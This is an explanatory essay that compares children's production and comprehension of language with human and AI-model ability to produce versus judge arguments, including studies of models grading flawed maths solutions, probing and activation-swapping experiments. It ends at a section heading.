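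But the lag continues long after children have learned to speak. Haman and colleagues found that three- to six-year-olds named fewer pictures than they could recognise, even when mispronounced words were accepted. Clark says in *First Language Vocabulary Acquisition* that the lag lasts for life, as adults still understand more than they produce. Gershkoff-Stowe and Hahn (2013) discuss a similar gap in adults learning new words. Adults can already speak, so a general lack of control over the mouth cannot explain this gap.

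Memory offers a better explanation for this later lag. As the psychologist Janellen Huttenlocher pointed out in 1974, a listener has to recognise a word's sound and recall its meaning, while a speaker starts with the meaning and has to recall the sound. When a child hears "banana", she only needs to remember enough of the word to tell it from others, because the person speaking supplies the rest. To say it, she must recall all the sounds in the right order. A partial memory of a word may therefore be enough to understand it but not to say it.

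Frank and colleagues propose a related explanation. A speaker has to select one specific word, while a listener usually chooses between a few possible responses in a particular situation. At breakfast, a child who hears "banana" may only have to decide which of three things on the table to reach for. To ask for the banana, she has to find the right word among all the words she knows.

This complicates the argument that tests create the gap. Giving a child four pictures to choose from certainly makes comprehension easier than production, but so do everyday settings such as breakfast. It is still right to correct for lucky guesses, because they don't show understanding. But a test that removed every difference between the two tasks would also remove some of the real difference between listening and speaking.

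Results from language models also suggest that this kind of lag can occur without an immature mouth. The models that Davidson and colleagues trained could recognise Hoibalbali as the cure before they could name it. In the study by Xia and colleagues, models often failed to produce a word from its definition but could produce it when given the first letter. These results may not have the same causes as a child's lag, but neither can be due to trouble pronouncing the word.

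Motor control therefore probably explains part of the lag in infants and much less of it in five-year-olds. None of these studies measured how much each cause contributes.

### From understanding a word to judging a claim

Strong evidence shows that children usually understand more words than they say, and that understanding usually begins first. The evidence is weaker on whether speaking requires understanding. A child may say "bye-bye" because people clap when she does, well before she knows what it means. In grammar, children sometimes produce a form before they understand it. *Production–comprehension asymmetries and the acquisition of evidential morphology* (Ünal and Papafragou, 2016) reports this for some Turkish word endings.

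The closest comparison with models also gives little evidence that they differ from people. In tests by Xia and colleagues, models recognised many words that they had failed to produce, as children and adults do. If models do reverse the human order, the reversal is more likely to appear when they have to understand or judge whole texts.

Studies of early words test whether an infant looks at a banana on hearing the word, not whether people can judge if a statement is true or find mistakes in a news summary. The fact that one-year-olds understand more words than they say doesn't show that an adult who writes good summaries will also be good at spotting the errors in someone else's.

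## Grammar that children use correctly before they understand it

Fraser, Bellugi and Brown (1963) ran the classic experiment on whether children understand grammar before they produce it. They used pairs of sentences such as "The sheep is jumping" and "The sheep are jumping", where only the verb shows whether there is more than one sheep. Young children understood these contrasts better than they produced them, as researchers usually find with early words.

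Fernald (1972), in *Control of grammar in imitation, comprehension, and production*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the scoring had inflated the number of errors in production. When Fernald repeated the study, comprehension was ahead with the original scoring, but without it there was no significant difference. This left the famous result with little support, though it doesn't prove that the two abilities were equal, because an experiment can miss a real gap. Baird (1972), in *On the role of chance in imitation-comprehension-production test results*, raised the related problem of lucky guesses, which help a child who points at one of two pictures far more than one who has to say a sentence.

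Looking tests later revived the case that comprehension comes before production. In one such test, a child sees two films side by side, one of Big Bird hugging Cookie Monster and the other of Cookie Monster hugging Big Bird, and hears a sentence that describes one of them. *Comprehension and Production in Early Language Development* (Bates, 1993) reports that children in such experiments understood several kinds of phrases and sentences weeks or months before they produced them. Bates thought these results had decisively settled the controversy, although typically only about two-thirds of the children looked longer at the matching film.

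Either of these characters could easily hug the other, so word order was the only clue to who was hugging whom. Children have much more trouble when another clue conflicts with word order. They also use some grammar correctly in their own speech while still misunderstanding it in other people's, which researchers call a reverse asymmetry.

### The car is hitting the boy

Chapman and Miller (1975) had 15 children, aged 20 to 32 months, act out sentences with toys. Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers, in *Asymmetries in Language Use Reveal Asymmetries in the Grammar*, give the results for four kinds of sentence:

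| Example | Acted out correctly |
|---|---|
| The girl is hitting the car | 94% |
| The boy is hitting the girl | 67% |
| The car is hitting the boat | 65% |
| The car is hitting the boy | 50% |

The children nearly always understood sentences in which a living thing acted on a lifeless one. When a lifeless thing acted on a living one, they often reversed the roles, for example by making the boy hit the car. Yet when the same children described what an experimenter was doing with the toys, they put the words in the right order more than 80% of the time, with little difference depending on which characters were living.

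In *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, Gisi Cannizzaro and Petra Hendriks looked for the same pattern in Dutch, which usually puts the subject first, as English does. They tested 15 two-year-olds (a few of whom had just turned three), 17 three-year-olds and 41 adults on sentences about animals and vehicles pushing or pulling one another. They tested comprehension by playing a sentence such as "The car is pushing the cow" and having the child point to one of two moving pictures. They tested production by having the child describe a single picture to a puppet whose eyes were closed.

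| | Two-year-olds | Three-year-olds | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right picture | 54% | 70% | 97% |
| Used the right word order | 81% | 92% | 100% |

Luck can't explain this gap, because a child who knew the words but ordered them at random would also be right half the time when speaking. After correction for guessing, the three-year-olds scored 40% for comprehension and 84% for production. They still scored higher for production when the researchers compared only the items on which a child had given a usable response in both tests.

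The result for two-year-olds is much less reliable. Ten of the 15 said too few usable sentences, so the 81% figure comes from only five children, who may have been the most advanced speakers.

Some researchers have objected that young children may seem to know word order only because they repeat sentences they have heard. The children in this experiment had already heard sentences of the same form, which probably helped them begin, but Cannizzaro and Hendriks point out that repeating those sentences wasn't enough to succeed. The two researchers also tracked the children's eyes and found that, like adults, the children looked at the one doing the pushing and then at the one being pushed. They take this as a sign that children plan sentences as adults do, but it would also fit a simpler habit of first naming whoever acts, which would give the right order even if the child didn't know that listeners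 rely on it.

### Goldilocks washed her

In "Goldilocks washed her", "her" must mean somebody other than Goldilocks. If she had washed herself, an adult would say "herself". *Children's interpretation of epithets* reports that children learning English, Dutch, Russian, Norwegian and other languages let the pronoun in sentences like this mean either Goldilocks or somebody else until they are at least six or seven.

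Children seem to use some pronouns well long before they reliably understand them. Zhang and Hudson (2018), in *The Development of Temporal Concepts*, write that children say "him" and "her" from the age of two or three but usually don't understand them as adults do before six. According to *Coherent discourse solves the pronoun interpretation problem* (2008), many studies have found that children as old as six and a half misread such pronouns about half the time, while two experiments on English-speaking children found almost perfect use in speech.

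Researchers still disagree about whether this delay comes from the children or from the tests. Klobučar (2024), in *The DPBE in English*, describes an argument by Conroy and colleagues that many experiments pushed children towards the wrong reading. For example, if a story barely mentions anyone but Goldilocks, a child may take the pronoun to mean Goldilocks because nobody else comes to mind. When Conroy and colleagues made all the possible people equally available, English-speaking children no longer showed the delay. *Coherent discourse solves the pronoun interpretation problem* likewise concludes that children can interpret pronouns when the surrounding story is clear enough.

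But Klobučar's later doctoral thesis, *The acquisition of Principle B* (March 2026), found a robust delay in English-speaking children and none in Hungarian- or German-speaking ones, although all three groups did the same task. If the task alone caused the mistakes, the other two groups should have made them too, unless something about English made the English-speaking children easier to mislead.

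Klobučar suggests that the cause is the similarity between "him" and "himself". The German equivalents, "ihn" and "sich", are more distinct, so English-speaking children may take longer to learn that the choice of word changes the meaning.

Birot gives a reason to doubt explanations of this kind. If children thought that "him" could also mean "himself", they should make the same mistake when they speak, and say "The elephant hit him" about an elephant that hit itself. This is a good objection to the idea that children simply have the wrong definition, but it is weaker against Klobučar's version, because children constantly hear adults say "himself" in such cases and could copy them before working out what "him" rules out.

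### Endings on verbs

Young children also use verb endings correctly before they seem to understand them. In "The sheep jumps" and "The sheep jump", only the verb shows whether there is one sheep or more than one. In several languages, children use such endings correctly in everyday speech at an early age but have failed comprehension tests until about age five.

*Asymmetries in the acquisition of subject-verb agreement in Dutch* (Verhagen and Blom, 2014) tested whether children still produce verb endings better than they understand them when both abilities are tested with the same materials. Dutch two- and three-year-olds chose pictures to match sentences and completed sentences aloud. They understood plural endings better than chance but not singular ones, and they produced both slightly better than they understood them. The gap was much smaller than earlier studies had assumed. Verhagen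 and Blom suggest that children learn an ending sooner when it is easy to hear and is a reliable clue, as the Dutch plural is. "Lopen" (the plural of "walk") has one more syllable than "loopt" (the singular).

The German word "sie" can mean "she" or "they", so in a sentence such as "Sie füttert den Hund" only the verb shows that one person is feeding the dog. Brandt-Kobele and Höhle (2010), in *What asymmetries within comprehension reveal about asymmetries between comprehension and production*, showed German three- and four-year-olds two pictures and played sentences in which only the verb ending gave the number. The children looked at the correct picture. When the researchers repeated the test and also asked the children to point, the children did no better than chance.

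### Did you see it or hear about it?

A Turkish speaker who saw Ali arrive can say "Ali geldi". Someone who only heard about it, or who worked it out from Ali's coat in the hall, would say "Ali gelmiş". Both mean Ali came, but the verb ending also shows how the speaker knows. Linguists call such endings evidential.

Ünal and Papafragou found that Turkish children aged three to six used these endings accurately but had difficulty understanding them when somebody else used them. The difficulty appeared in several tests, so it is unlikely to be due to the peculiarities of any one test.

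They then tested the children's reasoning about evidence without using the endings. The children could recognise how they themselves had learned something but had trouble working out how another person had learned it. This closely matches the pattern in their language, since a child can choose an ending just by knowing whether she saw Ali herself, but has to think about what her father saw to understand his.

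Such a child knows something of what the ending means, because she can apply it correctly to her own knowledge, but she can't apply it to someone else's.

### When the test is too hard

According to the task-demand account, children know more than comprehension tests show. Bates warned that comparing what we tell a child to do with what the child chooses to do can underestimate comprehension and overestimate production. A child can avoid sentences she finds hard when she speaks, but in a test she has to interpret whatever the experimenter says.

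The German verb endings are the best evidence for this account, because the children seemed to understand the endings when they only had to look, but not when they also had to point. A researcher who had used only the pointing test would have concluded that the children produced the endings before they understood them, which the looking test contradicts.

The same remedy didn't work for Dutch word order. Cannizzaro and Hendriks also had children just watch the two pictures while they listened. The children looked more and more at the correct picture, but on average never more than about 60% of the time, whereas adults reached almost 80%. The comparison is imperfect because only the adults were choosing a picture. Three-year-olds may also have found the looking test so easy that they stopped paying attention.

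An earlier experiment by Cannizzaro makes it harder to rank the tests by difficulty. Three-year-olds acted out the same kinds of sentences about animals and vehicles correctly 92% of the time, although researchers generally regard acting out as more demanding than choosing a picture. They were different children, but the result suggests that the 70% for picture choice may underestimate three-year-olds' comprehension. Seeing a picture of the wrong meaning may have tempted some children to choose it. If 92% is closer to the truth, three-year-olds hardly have a reverse asymmetry for these sentences. Two-year-olds still do, because they scored 59% acting out the sentences and 85% producing them.

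The Dutch children did better on sentences like "The dog is pushing the bus", where the one pushing is alive and the one being pushed is not, than on sentences like "The bus is pushing the dog". Cannizzaro and Hendriks take this as evidence against the task-demand account, because the two kinds of sentence would be equally hard if pointing were the whole problem. But a child struggling with a test may well fall back on assuming that living things do most of the pushing, so the pattern doesn't rule the account out.

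### How one grammar can give two results

Hendriks offers a different explanation, in which the child's grammar itself is responsible. The explanation uses Optimality Theory, which describes a grammar as a set of ranked rules that can conflict. When they do, people may break a lower-ranked rule to keep a higher-ranked one. A speaker starts with a meaning and looks for the sentence that best satisfies the rules, while a listener starts with a sentence and looks for the meaning that best satisfies them.

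Hendriks and colleagues apply this to word order with two rules. Here, the subject of a sentence about pushing means whoever pushes, and the object means whoever gets pushed. The living-subject rule favours a living subject over a non-living one, particularly when the object is alive. The subject-first rule puts the subject before the object. In adult English, the subject-first rule is more important. Hendriks and colleagues propose that young children know both rules but rank the living-subject rule higher.

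Suppose that a child with this ranking hears "The ball pushed the boy". The words are already fixed, so all she can choose is the meaning:

| Possible meaning | Living-subject rule | Subject-first rule |
|---|---|---|
| The ball did the pushing | Broken | Kept |
| The boy did the pushing | Kept | Broken |

Each meaning breaks one rule. The child gives more weight to the living-subject rule, so she decides that the boy did the pushing. An adult gives more weight to word order and correctly decides that the ball did.

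Now suppose that the child sees a ball roll into a boy and wants to describe it. This time the meaning is fixed, and she can choose only the order of the words:

| Possible sentence | Living-subject rule | Subject-first rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The ball pushed the boy" | Broken | Kept |
| "The boy pushed the ball" | Broken | Broken |

Any sentence she says will break the living-subject rule because the ball did the pushing, so that rule can't help her choose, however important she thinks it is. That leaves the subject-first rule, which gives "The ball pushed the boy". She says the sentence as an adult would, then misunderstands it when she hears it a minute later, using the same grammar both times.

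The account also explains why children so often have the opposite problem, understanding forms that they can't yet produce. In 1996, the linguist Paul Smolensky used this approach to show how a single grammar could allow this. A rule that favours simple sounds, for instance, may lead a child to say "nana", but she can still understand "banana" because the person speaking has already chosen the sounds. Trouble with speaking can therefore come from rules about form, and trouble with understanding from rules about meaning. *A unified explanation for production/comprehension asymmetries* (2007) adds that many of these gaps surprised the researchers who found them, because the traditional view of grammar gives no reason to expect any.

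### How well the ranking fits

The theory fits Chapman and Miller's results only roughly. A child who always ranked the living-subject rule higher would misunderstand "The car is hitting the boy" every time, but the children got it right half the time. She would also understand "The boy is hitting the girl" every time, because the living-subject rule favours neither meaning when both characters are alive, so she would follow the subject-first rule. The children got only 67% of these right. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that other things, such as what the child can see and what she knows about the world, also affect which character seems the more likely subject.

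The figures look more like those of children who sometimes follow word order and sometimes just pick the living thing, which leaves them guessing when both characters are living or neither is. In those cases, such children would score about 72%, halfway between 94% and 50%. The actual scores were 67% and 65%, much closer to 72% than to the 100% that the ranking predicts.

This simpler explanation also accounts for the reverse asymmetry. Children may rely on the reasonable clue that the living thing is usually the one acting when they listen, but not when they speak, because a speaker who has just watched the ball hit the boy already knows who did what.

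Cannizzaro and Hendriks have two reasons to think that the preference for living subjects belongs to grammar and is not just a child's rule of thumb. First, adults have it too. They were slower to choose the right picture, and slightly less accurate, when a vehicle did the pushing or pulling. Second, in Awtuw, a language of Papua New Guinea, listeners take the noun highest in animacy as the subject unless an ending marks it as the object. So a child who ranks the living-subject rule higher is using a ranking that some adult languages have. This makes the theory more plausible, although adults can use rules of thumb too.

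One of their results doesn't fit the theory. The Dutch children were also more likely to use the right word order when the subject was alive, even though the theory predicts that the living-subject rule should make no difference to speakers. The researchers suggest that people find the names of living things easier to recall. That may be true, but the theory then needs an extra assumption to explain the production results.

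Hendriks extends the argument to adults in *Asymmetries between Language Production and Comprehension*, since they also sometimes misunderstand what they hear. Hendriks concludes that language is less like a code in which each form has one fixed meaning than a system of signals that people have to interpret. The linguist Ana Pérez-Leroux calls the arguments "compelling yet controversial".

### What the speaker could have said

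Adults may avoid many of these mistakes by considering what else the speaker could have said. On hearing "Goldilocks washed her", they can reason that somebody who meant Goldilocks would have said "herself", so "her" must be someone else. If children don't take this step, both meanings seem possible and they have to guess, which would explain why they are wrong about half the time. It would also explain why they speak correctly, since a speaker already knows who washed whom.

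The same reasoning could help a child who is inclined to misunderstand "The ball pushed the boy". If the boy had done the pushing, the speaker could have said "The boy pushed the ball".

*Cognitive architectures and language acquisition* (2010) presents a computer model in which children fail to take this step because they process language too slowly. If so, they should do better when sentences are played more slowly. The researchers tested this with children, and the results supported the model. The task-demand account could also explain such an improvement, because slower speech makes any listening test easier.

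*Slowed Speech Input has a Differential Impact on On-line and Off-line Processing* (Love, Walenski and Swinney, 2009) describes a finding that is harder to reconcile with this account. Children as young as four seem to process pronouns much as adults do while listening, even though tests that ask for an answer afterwards suggest that their understanding of pronouns is delayed. If a child initially connects "her" to the right person, a later mistake can't simply be a failure to reach the right interpretation. The child may instead lose that interpretation while deciding how to answer.

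The Turkish endings are stronger evidence that perspective matters, because the children had the same trouble in tasks without language. But to understand "gelmiş", a listener has to work out how the speaker knows something, while to understand "her", she has to work out what else the speaker might have said. A child could be good at one of these inferences and bad at the other.

It would help to test, as Klobučar proposes, whether children who are good at understanding "some" are also good at understanding "him". People who hear "John ate some apples" usually conclude that he didn't eat all of them, because the speaker could have said "all". If children need the same kind of reasoning for pronouns, the two abilities should be linked. The task-demand account could also predict a link, since some children are better at tests in general, so researchers would need to compare these scores with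 the children's results on unrelated tests.

Pearl and Forsythe (2026), who study how Spanish-speaking children interpret pronouns, point out that children may differ from adults in what they know, how they use that knowledge, or both. The evidence here suggests that this varies from one part of grammar to another. Difficulty with the test explains the results for German verb endings well, and difficulty understanding what other people know explains those for Turkish verb endings. Neither difficulty has yet explained all the results for word order and pronouns.

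### Saying "next Monday" without knowing when it is

Children can also use words for time before they understand them. Zhang and Hudson describe a child of two and a half who put phrases such as "next Monday" and "last night" in the right places in sentences but used them for the wrong times. Children in another study began to say "tomorrow" at about two and a half and "yesterday" at about three. When a researcher gave children toys on successive days and asked for the one "from yesterday" or "for tomorrow", two-year-olds barely understood either word. Three-year-olds did better with "yesterday", and four-year-olds understood both.

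The child also gets the meaning wrong when she speaks, so this is not strictly a reverse asymmetry. But it is closer to what critics suspect of language models, because she has learned where a phrase goes in a sentence without learning what it refers to. By contrast, a child who says "The ball pushed the boy" after watching it happen knows what she means, but misunderstands the sentence when someone else says it.

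Children who use a form correctly before they understand it refute the idea that people can only produce language correctly if they understand it when others use it. A model that used a form well but misread it in someone else's text would therefore be doing something that people sometimes do. *The Generative AI Paradox* makes the narrower claim that people need understanding for expert production, which these children don't directly refute because they aren't experts.

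The resemblance is limited, though. Children's gaps involve particular constructions, and most close by age six or seven. GPT-4 contradicted itself about stories it had written, whereas these experiments tested children only on other people's sentences, so they don't show whether children also misunderstand their own.

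## How people and models compare at producing and judging arguments

The closest human comparison for judging arguments comes from research on how adults argue. One theory in this field predicts that people judge others' arguments more carefully than they make their own. A group of computer scientists has used this theory as the starting point for testing reasoning models.

### Two apartments

Mercier and Sperber propose in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue with each other. Listeners gain a lot from what others tell them, but a speaker may be mistaken or lying. A listener who believed only people she trusted would miss much useful information. Arguments help because she can check them herself.

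In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of Sarah and Martin, a couple choosing between an apartment in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Sarah prefers Soho. Martin won't change her mind just by saying they should take the Brooklyn apartment, so he points out that his commute from there would be shorter.

According to the theory, Martin will be biased and lazy. He will look for reasons to choose Brooklyn, because reasons to choose Soho wouldn't help him. He also won't anticipate every objection, because it is easier to wait and see which ones Sarah raises. If she says her commute would be longer, he can reply that she only goes to work twice a week. Sarah should be demanding enough to reject bad arguments, but objective enough to accept a good one even if she dislikes its conclusion.

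Most people who work alone on puzzles like the one about the price of the coat settle on the first answer that comes to mind, which is wrong, and then find reasons for it. But when someone gives them an argument for the right answer, those who were very confident in the wrong one are as likely to change their minds as those who weren't. Even three-year-olds can tell some good arguments from bad ones. In one experiment, they tended to believe a character who said that a dog had gone a certain way "because I've seen him" over one whose only reason was that the dog went in that direction.

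Groups also do much better than individuals on some logic puzzles. Mercier and Sperber report that about 10% of people solve a well-known card puzzle when they work alone, but 80% solve it in groups. If one person in ten can solve it alone, only about four in ten groups of five will include someone who can. Discussion must therefore do more than spread an answer one member already had.

The theory also implies that a good argument should work whoever makes it, as a mathematical proof does. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how they judged the arguments.

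### Rejecting your own argument

It is hard to show that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, because the arguments usually differ. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) solved this problem by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's.

The researchers had 237 people solve five logic puzzles online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining the choice. The participants then saw each puzzle again with their earlier answer, alongside another answer and an argument for it, both supposedly from somebody else. They could keep their answer or change it. On one puzzle, the researchers told each participant that she had given an answer she hadn't, and presented her real answer and argument as another person's.

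Afterwards, 53% of the participants said that they had noticed. Of the 108 others in the analysis, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they weren't rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer and then argued for it, and they could change their answer as they did so. They later judged arguments of their own that were presented as somebody else's. Among those who didn't notice this, arguing had not helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, as they had abandoned 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. When they judged the same arguments as somebody else's, they rejected 43% of those for right answers and 69% of those for wrong ones.

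Some of these rejections may be due to inertia, since people could reject the argument by keeping the answer they believed was theirs. But inertia can't explain why they rejected a larger share of the bad arguments than of the good ones.

Trouche and colleagues also point out that the participants who missed the trick gave more right answers after judging the arguments. Their score on the switched puzzle rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. But they first chose among five answers and then, in effect, between two. Corrected for guessing, the scores hardly change, from 26% to 24% and from 29% to 28%. This correction is a little too strict because the wrong answer they saw was tempting. Still, the rise in scores is weak evidence that people judge arguments better than they produce them. The difference between how often they rejected good and bad arguments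 is stronger evidence.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt. The people who noticed the trick had tended to do well on the puzzles, so those who remained may not have been paying much attention. Trouche and colleagues suspect that many who said they had noticed the trick hadn't, since only 32% of this group in the first experiment could say which puzzle had changed. Either way, the result mostly describes people who were weaker at the puzzles.

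### Objections to the theory

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020) doubts that evolution could have produced the bias in Martin's arguments. Dogramaci points out that a bias towards one's own side only helps to spread what one already believes, which may not be useful, whereas Martin would benefit from being able to make Sarah believe whatever suited him. If I persuade you that I know where to find good food, you may help me to get more of it, or you may eat it yourself. Sternberg (2011), in *When reasoning is persuasive but wrong*, points out that a persuasive argument for something false can be fatal.

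These are objections to the evolutionary explanation of why people reason as they do. Even if it is wrong, people could still be lazy when they argue and strict when they listen.

Other critics question whether people are good judges at all. Wolfe (2011), in *Some empirical qualifications to the arguments for an argumentative theory*, says research has found people prone to fallacies in understanding and judging arguments as well as in making them. Mercier and Sperber rely partly on an experiment in which students who would have to sit a proposed exam were swayed much more by strong arguments for it than by weak ones. A commentary printed just before Weber and Johnson's *Query theory* calls this evidence circular, because researchers had chosen the "strong" arguments by testing which ones people found convincing. This criticism is fair for research on persuasion, but it doesn't apply to logic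 puzzles, whose right answers are fixed in advance.

The theory also gives little reason to expect that people will spot bad reasoning behind a conclusion they accept. Trouche and colleagues say that people are strict mainly when they disagree with a conclusion. When they agree with it, they accept more arguments and are worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones. Mercier leaves open whether people's prior beliefs affect how they judge an argument when they first hear it.

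### A right answer with bad reasoning

This is the situation in which Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested reasoning models. So that a model couldn't succeed just by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, the researchers made 1,001 mathematics solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They used four kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Example |
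|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | They removed a necessary fact from the question | The question no longer gives the size of a class, but the solution starts from 24 students |
| Shuffled steps | They put the steps in random order | The solution gives Jake's viewing hours for Friday before working out the earlier days it depends on |
| Missing step | They removed an essential step | Henry has 40 miles of his bike trip left after his first stop, "so" he rode 25 miles between stops |
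| Circular reasoning | They had Gemini 3 Flash assert the answer in grand language | Jeff must have 20 toy trucks because 20 is the unique number that completes the collection |

One control set paired sound reasoning with right answers, and the other paired flawed reasoning with wrong answers. A model that only compares answers will do well on both controls but fail the main test.

Models and people marked solutions from 0 to 3, following the same written guide and six worked examples. A flaw counted as caught if the solution got less than full marks. The researchers tested production separately, by asking for a solution to the original problem and checking its final answer.

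All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. But when the answer was right and the reasoning was flawed, OpenAI's o1 caught only 25.2% of the flaws and GPT 5 caught 51.6%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%.

Gemini had written the solutions with wrong answers, so their style might have made them easy to catch. To test this, the researchers had Gemini write 240 more that imitated the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested still caught between 89% and 99.6% of them.

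The human participants were 195 American adults with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and marked nine solutions, all based on different problems. Half did the marking first. They solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer. They spent less time marking than solving, whereas models wrote more when they marked these flawed solutions than when they solved problems.

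### People were worse at marking, too

This comparison is better than most earlier ones because the same people solved problems and marked solutions. People were also about six points worse at marking than at solving, so the comparison does not show that models reverse a human order. The models differed from people in the size of this gap.

The size of the difference also depends on how we count. People gave full marks to only 83.1% of the sound solutions, fewer than any model did, so some of their success at catching flaws may come from a greater readiness to take marks off. To account for this, we can average the scores for sound solutions and for flawed ones with right answers, then correct for guessing. The models' corrected scores in the table below are ranges, calculated from the lowest and highest scores that any model got for sound solutions, 90.5% and 96.6%.

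| | Solved the problem | Caught flaws behind right answers | Marking, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 74.5% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | At least 94.7% | 83.4% | 74–80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least 94.7% | 78.9% | 69–76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | At least 94.7% | 53.7% | 44–50% |
| GPT 5 | At least 94.7% | 51.6% | 42–48% |
| o1 | At least 94.7% | 25.2% | 16–22% |

On this measure, people were about 23 points worse at marking than at solving. Claude Fable 5's gap was between 15 and 26 points, so it may have been no larger than the human gap. GPT 5's was still about twice as large as the human gap, and o1's was more than three times as large.

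The comparison also favours people, because people saw only primary-school word problems from a set called GSM8K, while the models also had to mark solutions to harder problems, on which they did worse. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still beat people at both solving and marking. Only the three older models in the table fit the pattern in *The Generative AI Paradox*, where a model produces better work than people but understands it less well.

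The researchers also scored solvers only on their final answer, while markers had to find fault with the reasoning. They would have counted the solution about Henry's bike trip as correct if a model had written it, even with the step missing. Scoring the reasoning in people's and models' own solutions would show whether they produce better arguments than they can judge.

### Is a missing step a mistake?

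In one problem, Henry's trip is 60 miles long, and he stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop, then 25 miles as the distance between the stops, without showing the subtraction of 15 from 40. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but attributed it to mental arithmetic by the student and gave the solution full marks.

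Many teachers would do the same. The marking guide does say that "logical leaps" should lose marks, but none of its six worked examples shows a missing step. People scored close to chance on these solutions, and every model did badly. This part of the test may measure how strict a marker is about showing working more than how well the marker follows an argument.

The case against the models is stronger for shuffled steps, because one of the worked examples has its steps in the wrong order and gets only 1 mark out of 3. GPT-5.4 identified the solution about Jake as scrambled but found "no real logical flaw" and gave it 3, contrary to the guide.

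Removing a premise creates the most serious flaw, because nobody can work out the answer from what remains of the question. Circular reasoning is also a clear fault, and models caught most of it.

### Answer confirmation

Sun and colleagues think much of the failure comes from "answer confirmation bias". A model that has the right answer is more likely to overlook or excuse bad reasoning in a solution that reaches that answer. They give three kinds of evidence for this.

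Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the models' written reasoning by how each model did the marking and how it dealt with the flaw. The models often solved the problem themselves before looking at the steps. When the answer was right, they often missed the flaw or noticed something odd and explained it away. They rarely explained flaws away when the answer was wrong.

However, Haiku's sorting was not very reliable. When the researchers checked 100 cases by hand, they agreed with Haiku 73% of the time about whether a model had first solved the problem itself or gone through the steps. A sorter that always chose "went through the steps" would have agreed with them 62% of the time. Haiku saw only a summary of the closed models' reasoning.

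Some of the supposed excuses are also defensible. The solution about Jeff's 60 toy vehicles says that 20 is the number that, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60". GPT 6 Astra read this as an equation, in which the trucks plus twice as many cars make 60. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote such an equation, but the sentence more or less states it in words. Still, the solution never shows how to get from the equation to 20, so the model was too generous in giving it full marks.

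### Looking inside the model

The second kind of evidence comes from probes, simple programs trained to detect specific information in a network's internal activity as it processes text. Sun and colleagues studied four models whose internals researchers can inspect, training a probe to tell sound solutions that the model had accepted from flawed ones that it had rejected. In GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of these two kinds. But on flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe did worse than chance, and it increasingly classed them as sound as the model wrote out its reasoning.

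The researchers conclude that a right answer distorts the model's internal representation of the reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the reasoning was sound. This could have happened because the model had accepted every sound solution and rejected every flawed one in the probe's training examples. The probe would then be wrong about exactly the flawed solutions that the model accepted, and it would become more certain as the verdict approached.

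To deal with this, the researchers also trained a probe on all three groups. In GPT-oss-20B, it was still close to chance on the solutions that had fooled the model. But a separate breakdown by type of flaw gives a different picture:

| Shuffled solutions | Model caught the flaw | Probe detected the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 23% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 93% |

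For GPT-oss-20B, the probe must have been right about roughly four out of five of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted. So the model's internal activity distinguished most of them from sound solutions, even though its verdict didn't. The probe may have detected only that the steps were out of order, not that the model recognised this as a fault. That would fit GPT-5.4's response to Jake's solution, in which the model detected the jumbled order but still accepted the solution. With missing premises, the probe did little better than the models, which suggests that the models had not detected the gaps.

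### Swapping the answer

The third kind of evidence is a causal experiment. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added one to the answer, so that 9 hours became 10. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read the wrong answer. Then they gave it the original solution again but replaced its activity at the right answer with this recording. The answer in the text was still 9, but the model processed that part as if it were 10.

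| Model | Verdicts that changed when the researchers altered the text | When they swapped the activity in every layer | When they swapped it in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 70% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 81% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87% | 86% | 44% |

More than half of the verdicts in every model changed from "correct" to "incorrect" when the researchers swapped the activity throughout the network. The rate did not differ significantly between types of flaw. This is good evidence that the answer affects the verdict.

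This result is weaker evidence that a right answer stops models from noticing bad reasoning, because a wrong answer is an extra mistake that any sensible marker would penalize. In one example, a student simplifies an expression with a lot of empty talk about axioms. GPT-oss-20B first accepted the solution. After the right answer was replaced with a wrong one, it rejected the solution, but only because the answer now seemed to begin with 22 instead of 21. It still did not object to the empty reasoning. In another example, the model called the answer correct even after the swap.

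The experiment therefore shows that these models rely heavily on the answer when they grade a solution. Researchers could test whether a correct answer also keeps the models from assessing the reasoning by removing the answer and asking whether each step follows from the ones before it.

People seem to have a similar weakness. They caught fewer flaws behind right answers than behind wrong ones (74.5% compared with 80.3%). The same two explanations are possible here. Agreeing with a conclusion may make people less careful, but wrong answers also give them an extra mistake to find.

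### Training models to follow the steps

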